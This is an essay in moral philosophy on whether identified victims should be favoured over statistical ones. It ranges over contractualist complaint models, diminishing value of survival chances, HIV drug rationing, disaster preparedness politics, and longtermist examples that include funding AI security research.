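Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, considers whether a harm should count for less because it is unlikely to befall any given person. As Steuwer (2021) retells the example in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, a comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States, and the government can stop it in two ways. In one, a Florida man called Bob Johnson will lose his leg. The other will spread dust over California and kill exactly one of its 40 million residents, a person with a rare genetic predisposition. Each Californian's risk is 1 in 40 million, comparable to the risk of crossing a road. If the strength of their complaints depends on that risk, the government should save Bob's leg and let a Californian die. Otsuka thinks this is clearly wrong. One Californian is certain to die from the dust, and the government would know who it was if it had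 better information.

Suppose that the two people in danger among the 2,000 also carry a fatal gene. Their prospects are as bad as Ann's, and the only difference is that nobody has tested them. According to Żuradzki, Frick's view is that the official should treat the carriers as identified if a test is simple and free, but may discount their complaints if it is extremely expensive. Żuradzki objects that the right decision would then depend on the price of a genetic test, and perhaps on whether the official felt like finding out. This is a serious weakness in a theory about what people can justify to one another, since a carrier would hardly accept the lack of a test as a reason for counting her life at a thousandth of Ann's.

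Otsuka then replaces the dust with a giant roulette wheel in the sky that will kill one Californian at random, so nobody is doomed beforehand any more. Otsuka thinks that Bob should still lose his leg. Steuwer disagrees, holding that people whose fate is already fixed have full complaints even if nobody can name them, while people who face a truly random danger have discounted ones. Ann's complaint would then be no stronger than a gene carrier's, but a thousand times stronger than the complaint of anyone facing a random process.

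In another case, each Californian has a separate gun pointed at them with a 1 in 40 million chance of firing. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one person dies and a 26 percent chance that at least two do. It is hard to believe that adding a tiny chance that the wheel kills nobody would make it acceptable. But that would follow if the wheel were wrong and the guns permissible because only the wheel is sure to kill.

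Żuradzki separates several degrees of identifiability that are easy to confuse. Ann is identified, because the official can pick her out beforehand. If the official saves her, the two people who die are identifiable afterwards. If the official protects the 2,000 instead, nobody may ever learn who would have died. There might still be a fact about who they were, as there is with the gene carriers, and Żuradzki calls such people unidentifiable. Or there might be no such fact, because the deaths would have depended on a random process that never took place. He calls only people in this last situation "statistical", a narrower use than Schelling's, and thinks the beneficiaries of mass vaccination may be among them. He knows of no experiment that distinguishes between these possibilities.

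Caspar Hare asked in 2012 whether it matters that there may be no fact about who would have died. If there is none, protecting the 2,000 rescues no one in particular. It is slightly good for each of them, because it raises their chance of survival from 0.999 to 1, whereas saving Ann is very good for her. Hare argues that, other things being equal, it is better to concentrate good effects on one person and to spread bad effects over many. But he applies this only when the numbers are equal. He says the duty to help two merely statistical people is stronger than the duty to help one identified person, so on his view the official should protect the 2,000.

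Żuradzki doubts that even this limited preference is justified, because it would make the choice between two vaccines depend on whether they fail at random or in people with a particular gene, even if the same number of people would die either way.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, defends favouring identified people on contractualist grounds. Zameska imagines a choice between firing a revolver at a person, with one of six chambers loaded, and destroying a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing somebody. The risk of killing is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box, because people owe justifications only to those who actually exist, and the box may be empty. The same reasoning favours identified victims over statistical ones, who may not exist.

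This gives little reason to favour Ann, since all 2,000 of the others exist and two of them will certainly die without protection. Even where the number of deaths is uncertain, prevention usually protects real people who each face a risk, much like the person in front of the revolver. Zameska also considers a box with a one in six chance of containing a hundred people. The same reasoning seems to support destroying that box too, which Zameska blames on contractualism's general rule against adding up complaints.

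### Survival chances with diminishing value

Stefánsson (2024), in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, adds up the effects on different people, but gives an increase in someone's chance of survival more weight when that chance is low. This resembles the common view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. It also explains why many people would toss a coin to decide which of two patients gets the only available kidney. On this view, raising one patient's chance from zero to one half is worth more than raising the other's from one half to one.

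Suppose, for illustration, that the moral value of a survival chance p is its cube root, v(p) = ∛p. Saving Ann raises her chance from 0 to 1 and adds 1 unit of value. Protecting one of the 2,000 adds 1 − ∛0.999, or about 0.00033, so protecting them all adds about 0.67, and the official should save Ann. If the money could instead protect 4,000 people, four of whom would otherwise die, it would add about 1.33, and the official should protect them. With this function, preventing one expected death among people who are nearly safe adds about a third as much value as saving Ann, so protecting the group becomes the better choice at about three expected deaths.

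There is no moral reason to choose the cube root in particular. Stefánsson's illustrations use the square root, which gives 1.0003 for the 2,000 against 1 for Ann, practically a tie. His argument requires only a function of this general shape, and he sets four conditions that any defence of favouring identified people should meet. One is that it should not favour them regardless of how many others die, and the case of the 4,000 shows that the cube root meets this condition. Another is that it should sometimes favour them even when more people die as a result, as the cube root does with Ann and the 2,000.

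The preference should also be weaker where everyone is in danger. Suppose the 2,000 lived in a place so dangerous that protecting them raised each person's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.501. This would still save two lives on average, but it would now add about 1.06, slightly more than saving Ann. Finally, the defence must value all lives equally. The cube root does this, because raising a person's chance from 0.1 to 0.2 adds the same amount whoever they are.

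Stefánsson means objective chances, which do not depend on what the official knows. If two of the 2,000 carry a gene that is certain to kill them, their chances of survival are presumably zero already, and protecting them adds 2 units against Ann's 1. His proposal therefore avoids the problem about the price of a genetic test, but it supports favouring Ann only if the danger to the others is a matter of chance.

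A bigger difficulty is that the proposal is least definite about people who are almost safe. Stefánsson allows that the value of extra chance may rise again near certainty, perhaps from 0.99 upwards, because otherwise his view would lead us to take too many risks with large groups. All 2,000 people are in that range, so a bonus of just 0.0002 per person for reaching complete safety would make protecting them worth more than saving Ann. These are some of the most common cases, since vaccines and safety measures often protect people whose chances are already this good.

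The view also implies that chances should be spread in ways that few people would accept. Suppose four people are in one sinking lifeboat and one person is in another, and a rescuer can reach only one boat. With the square root, the best option is a lottery with a 6 percent chance of saving the one and letting the four drown. If the official in Ann's case may use a lottery, the best one under the cube root gives her about a 35 percent chance, so the view no longer supports simply saving her. And if a million people are certain to die, giving each of them a one in a million chance is worth 10,000 times as much under the cube root as saving one person for sure, although both save one life on average. A function that rose less steeply near zero would give a smaller figure but the same ranking.

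Nir Eyal's wartime example in the 2015 volume raises another doubt. During an air raid on a crowded city, a street lamp left on by mistake makes one house a target. Turning it off would be expensive and would only cause the bombs to fall on some other house. Stefánsson accepts that there is a reason to pay to turn it off, because doing so takes people out of concentrated danger, even though just as many will die.

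The most serious problem with the view is that it can reject an option that is better however events turn out. Whichever two of the 2,000 are in danger, protecting the group leaves one person dead instead of two, yet the cube root ranks saving Ann higher. In *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, Stefánsson accepts that his view breaks State Dominance, the decision theorists' rule against such choices, but argues that the rule is mistaken. He imagines one person who enjoys risk and another who dislikes it. One of them must take a gamble between a good life and a poor one, and the other will get a life in between. Both would prefer the risk-lover to take the gamble. But the possible outcomes are equally good whoever takes it, so an impartial planner who follows State Dominance has to be indifferent.

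This is a good reason to let people's attitudes to risk break a tie, but a much weaker reason to choose an option that kills one more person in every possible state of the world, especially when the 2,000 have not agreed to it.

### Equal worth, empathy and public decisions

Other contributors to the 2015 volume doubt that identification matters at all. Dan Brock argues that because all human lives have equal moral worth, saving more of them is better if nothing else differs. Anyone who favours Ann must find a difference that is compatible with this equality. Matthew Adler judges policies by how well people's lives go in each possible outcome, giving extra weight to the worst off. This could favour someone who would die young, but not someone just because they are known.

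Michael Slote thinks that morality rests on empathy, which responds more strongly to a definite, present danger than to an indefinite future one. He concludes that it is right, as well as natural, to spend more on identified people. His view explains why an official might find it painful to abandon Ann, but it makes her claim to help depend on other people's feelings, and, as Stefánsson points out, some people may inspire no empathy in anyone.

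In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" for the impulse to save identifiable people in imminent danger of death, even when the money might do more good elsewhere. The term describes the Chilean rescue well, but the impulse needs further support as a moral rule. It also combines identification with urgency. If the 2,000 would not die until next year, the official might rescue Ann now and hope to find more money later. The official would not have that reason if all the deaths would happen this week.

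Norman Daniels takes a middle position. He thinks Ann is worse off than the others because the risk is concentrated on her, and that this "may matter morally in breaking ties but not do more". Żuradzki replies that a concern for fair chances does not always favour the identified person. Suppose five men will die without help, and a rescuer can save either Anthony or one of the other four, chosen at random. Sharing out the chances fairly then means choosing at random among the four.

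Daniels also argues that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about how much weight concentrated risk deserves, and that no philosophical argument is likely to settle the matter. He therefore wants these decisions made through a fair public process. In his wider work on healthcare rationing, such a process requires officials to publish their reasons, rely on considerations that the people affected can accept as relevant, and hear appeals. An official choosing between Ann and the other 2,000 would have to defend the decision in public to whoever was not chosen.

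## Prevention and risks to future people

Health officials in poor countries have faced a real version of the choice between Ann and the 2,000. Antiretroviral drugs keep people with HIV alive, and by 2012 trials had shown that the same drugs can also stop the virus from spreading. In one trial of pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), uninfected people who took the drugs caught HIV from their infected partners 62 to 73 percent less often. In another trial, infected people who started treatment early were 96 percent less likely to infect their partners. But these countries had too few drugs even for patients who would die without them.

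Macklin and Cowan (2012), in *Given Financial Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs*, argue that patients who already need treatment should come first. Infected people who are still fairly healthy should come second, since they will need the drugs eventually and early treatment protects their partners. Macklin and Cowan consider it unethical to give the drugs to uninfected people as prevention (PrEP) while patients die. They think three reasons together outweigh the aim of preventing the most deaths: the rule of rescue, the greater urgency of the patients' need, and the idea that sick people are worse off than healthy ones. They add that a patient is almost certain to benefit, whereas PrEP works only if healthy people take their pills reliably.

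Rennie replied in *Ethical Use of Antiretroviral Resources for HIV Prevention in Resource Poor Settings* (2013) that all three principles assume what they should prove. Someone who catches HIV next year will be just as sick as today's patient, and in just as urgent need. The principles favour today's patient only if present suffering counts for more than future suffering. Rennie also finds Macklin and Cowan's position inconsistent, because they would still spend money on condoms and counselling when it could buy more drugs for the dying.

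Rennie is right about timing, but the point about certainty still holds, since two trials of PrEP in women found no reduction in infections. How much this matters varies by place. Rennie cites mathematical models that suggest reserving PrEP for groups in which more than 5 percent of people catch HIV each year. At that rate, giving the drugs to 100 people for a year might prevent about three infections, so preventing each infection takes roughly 30 years' worth of pills. Using that many pills for prevention while patients are dying is less extravagant than it sounds, because a person who stays uninfected will not need decades of treatment later.

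The conflict is also smaller than it first appears, because treating an infected person protects others too. In 2015 the World Health Organization began recommending treatment for everyone with HIV, however healthy they were. If there are enough drugs for everyone infected, officials don't have to choose between treating people and stopping them from infecting others. They must still decide how much to spend on uninfected people, and if money runs short they must choose between the sickest patients and those most likely to pass on the virus. Zhang, Bärnighausen and Eyal (2019), in *Reply*, warned that such rationing was becoming more likely as donors cut their commitments.

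### Relief, preparedness and votes

Governments face a similar choice over floods, storms and earthquakes. From 1985 to 2010, the US federal government devoted 3 percent of its disaster spending to preparedness and 97 percent to relief, according to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021). In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra asked whether voters encourage this imbalance. They compared federal relief and preparedness spending in each of 3,141 counties with the county's presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings between elections.

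The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief. On average, it gained no votes from spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent this way prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

Healy and Malhotra measured votes, spending and damage but not voters' reasons, though they suggest several. Relief mostly reaches people as direct payments, while preparedness money mostly goes to things that a whole community shares. Voters may not notice a flood defence, may credit it to a later president or may be unable to tell how bad the flood would have been without it. They may also care little about the future. None of these explanations requires a preference for identified victims. Many voters may also have rewarded the government for helping them or their neighbours. The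 payments went to their own counties, whereas Schelling's puzzle is about what people will give to strangers.

Later research casts doubt on the idea that voters dislike preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino, in work described by WashU, attribute opposition mainly to missing or mistaken information about its advantages. In a 2022 study summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Governments may therefore neglect prevention partly because politicians misjudge what voters want.

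In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argued that people neglect rare catastrophes because they can recall no recent example and because a mass of nameless victims moves them less than one identified person. The second reason is a conjecture, and large experiments that found little or no preference for identified victims weaken it. Even so, people might neglect a catastrophe simply because they hardly respond to the number of lives at stake.

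### Three kinds of future victim

Some future victims will exist whatever anyone decides now. A child alive today may catch HIV at twenty or die in an earthquake at sixty. These are ordinary statistical lives. Ex ante contractualism and the argument from full information both apply to them as they do to the 2,000, and the delay before the harm makes no difference to either.

Some future people will exist only if we make a particular choice. An energy policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few centuries the population may be entirely different from the one another policy would have produced. Suppose the policy leaves these people with a damaged climate but lives still worth living. They cannot complain that another policy would have been better for them, because they would never have been born under it. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this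 the non-identity problem.

The nonidentity problem undermines both sides of the dispute about Ann. A contractualist has to find someone the policy has made worse off, and there may be no such person. Full information doesn't help in the usual way either, since a list of names would only show that the victims of one policy would not exist under the other. Someone who judges policies by how well people's lives go, whoever those people are, can still say that the damaging policy is worse. Martin considers in *Navigating Nonidentity* (2024) whether Scanlon's contractualism could deal with the problem by appealing to types of persons. An official might then have to justify a policy to whoever lives on a low-lying coast in 2200, without asking which individuals they will be.

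If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived afterwards will never exist, so Zameska's claim that people owe justifications only to those who actually exist has force here. The case for bringing these future people into existence has to rest on the value of creating good lives, which is a separate and equally contested question. But extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, so some of the reasons to prevent it concern victims who exist and could object to their deaths.

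### A hundred people now or ten billion later

Suppose an official can either save 100 people who will otherwise die this year or reduce the risk of death by one in a million for each of ten billion future people. To avoid the non-identity problem, suppose the same ten billion people will exist either way. Reducing the risk would prevent 10,000 deaths on average, a hundred times as many as the rescue. But each of the 100 has a complaint a million times as strong as any one future person's. If the official must compare complaints one at a time and ex ante, the 100 take priority, however many future people there are.

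Stefánsson's proposal, which gives extra weight to chances for people who have little chance of surviving, does not support this verdict. If the future people are nearly safe even without protection, the cube root from Ann's case makes protecting them worth about 3,300 units, compared with 100 for the rescue.

The argument from full information depends on how the risks are connected. If each future person faces a separate danger, protecting them will almost certainly save between 9,600 and 10,400 people, and an official who could see the future would protect them. But suppose there is only one danger, a catastrophe that will kill either all ten billion people or nobody. The money then has a one in a million chance of saving all of them. The expected number of lives saved is still 10,000, but an official who could see the future would almost certainly find that the money would save no one,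 and would rescue the 100 instead.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, uses this difference against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate many of our choices. Longtermists point out that the future may contain so many people that even a tiny improvement in each person's prospects adds up to a vast expected benefit. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number of future people at 100 trillion or more.

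In Curran's main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay to treat ten dying patients or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one in a million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. This would prevent 50 deaths on average, but ex ante each patient has a far stronger complaint than any citizen.

A longtermist might argue that, ex post, the 50 people who would otherwise die have complaints as strong as the patients'. Curran replies that no possible outcome contains these 50 people, because either all 100 million people die in the catastrophe or none do. There are therefore 100 million possible complaints of death, and Arthur must discount each one heavily because the research lowers the probability of the catastrophe by only five in ten million. The patients therefore have the stronger claim ex post as well as ex ante.

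Curran also considers philosophers who let smaller complaints add up when they are close enough in size to the largest one. These philosophers would save ten people from quadriplegia instead of one from death, but would not let one person die to prevent any number of headaches. Curran argues that a tiny risk of death is more like a headache. She imagines Harry, who sees a child choking across a road. It would be wrong for him to stay put just because a car might appear and kill him. Curran concludes that if a tiny risk does not excuse Harry from helping, it cannot support a complaint that competes with one about near-certain death.

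She exempts projects that would reliably help future people, such as leaving money in trust. She leaves open whether we should give up longtermism or the limits on adding up complaints, and suspects that no moral theory can consistently satisfy our intuitions about both.

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, shows that the conflict does not depend on uncertainty. In one example, Lisa can spend $1 million either to save one person's life or to set up a foundation that is sure to treat at least a million people's minor ailments over several centuries. Anyone who refuses to let minor complaints add up will save the life. In another, Sarah chooses between giving cash to about a thousand very poor households and funding AI research with a tiny chance of benefiting an enormous number of people. Heikkinen compares these uncertain benefits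 to Schelling's statistical lives.

Heikkinen applies similar reasoning to extinction. Even if coming into existence benefits a person, the benefit is plausibly smaller than that of escaping extreme poverty. A potential future person would therefore have a weak complaint even if the chance of preventing extinction were high. Heikkinen thinks longtermists would do better to reject the limits on adding up complaints than to work within them.

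But Heikkinen also accepts Frick's point that a large enough difference in numbers can outweigh the strongest complaint, and so stipulates that the AI research is not overwhelmingly better in expectation. This is a large concession, because longtermists usually claim that the difference is overwhelming. If 100 trillion people really could benefit, someone with Frick's mixed view might well side with the longtermists.

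### Whether the same reasoning forbids ordinary prevention

*If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that contractualists should prefer helping people now to reducing the risk of a global catastrophe. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. But bed nets are also prevention, and nobody knows which children they will save, so a patient who is certain to die has a stronger complaint than any one child who might catch malaria.

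Curran confronts this problem in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter in a collection of essays on longtermism. A city of ten million people lies beneath a volcano that has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing them all. A government can either protect the city or pay to treat one dying man, Donald. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives on average, but each resident's risk is only 1 in 2,000. Because the eruption would kill everyone or no one, the reasoning about Arthur's donation favours Donald both ex ante and ex post. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept.

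One of Curran's answers is to judge a whole programme of disaster prevention instead of a single project. If a government protected 2,000 such cities from separate volcanoes, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one volcano would erupt, in which case the programme would save millions of lives. Curran admits that even a 70 percent chance of saving people gives them a weaker complaint than certain death gives Donald, and that a useless project could pass the test if it were included in a useful programme. The rule is also somewhat arbitrary, because it permits an engineering project as one of 2,000 but forbids the same project on its own.

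Her other answer depends on why the chance of saving anyone is low. An evacuation plan works well if the volcano erupts, and the longer the period a government considers, the more likely it is that the city will need the plan. It is uncertain whether most attempts to influence the far future work at all, and considering a longer period does not remove that uncertainty. Flood defences and speculative research do differ in this way. But both answers rely on the ex post view, so they don't help an ex ante contractualist, for whom Donald still comes first.

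In *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, Kelleher (2013) asks whether prevention matters less when it gives each person only a tiny benefit. If 300 million people each have a 2 in 10 million chance of dying from a disease, halving that risk prevents 30 deaths on average. Each person gains only as much safety as they would by skipping one average car trip. People take such trips to buy a cupcake, so it seems reasonable for each of them to give up that much safety to save a stranger.

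Kelleher discusses an example from Tony Hope that shows what can go wrong with this reasoning. A party of 100,000 rescuers can save one trapped miner if each rescuer accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Each rescuer might be right to volunteer, as Harry is right to cross the road, but about ten of them will die to save one man. So Harry's case does not show that tiny risks can never add up. As Kelleher points out, the rescuers take on a new danger, while people who miss out on prevention keep one they already had, but more people die despite this difference.

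Kelleher's own example removes that difference. A retreating army has left two automated firing squads running, and there is time to stop only one. One will kill the single prisoner in front of it. The other will kill one of 1,000 prisoners, chosen at random. Kelleher sees no reason to stop one rather than the other, although the lone prisoner's complaint is a thousand times as strong as anyone else's. He concludes that comparing complaints one by one is the wrong method for such choices, and that prevention should come first when it saves more lives. He is not sure how far to trust his intuition about the firing squads, but notes that Daniels, Brock and Daniel Wikler also support prevention in such cases, for different reasons.

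Philosophers who let some complaints add up could reach the same result by comparing the harms before discounting them for probability. A possible death in the city is as bad as Donald's death, so the residents' complaints could together outweigh his. Curran objects that this rule would ban a flight path over a remote island if it created even a minuscule risk to the one inhabitant, since no amount of convenience for passengers could count against a death. A broader rule might avoid this problem by letting complaints add up if they are comparable either before or after discounting. It would permit both the flight path and the volcano project and would still never let headaches outweigh a death. But it would also let the tiny risks that longtermists care about add up, and so far its only justification is that it gives convenient answers.

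Kelleher's example is closer to vaccination than to preventing a rare catastrophe, because the second gun is certain to kill someone. If it instead had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 1,000 prisoners and otherwise killed nobody, the average number of deaths would be the same, but stopping it would probably save nobody, and the lone prisoner would die. Anyone who thinks this difference affects the choice has a reason to treat ordinary prevention differently from a small reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe.
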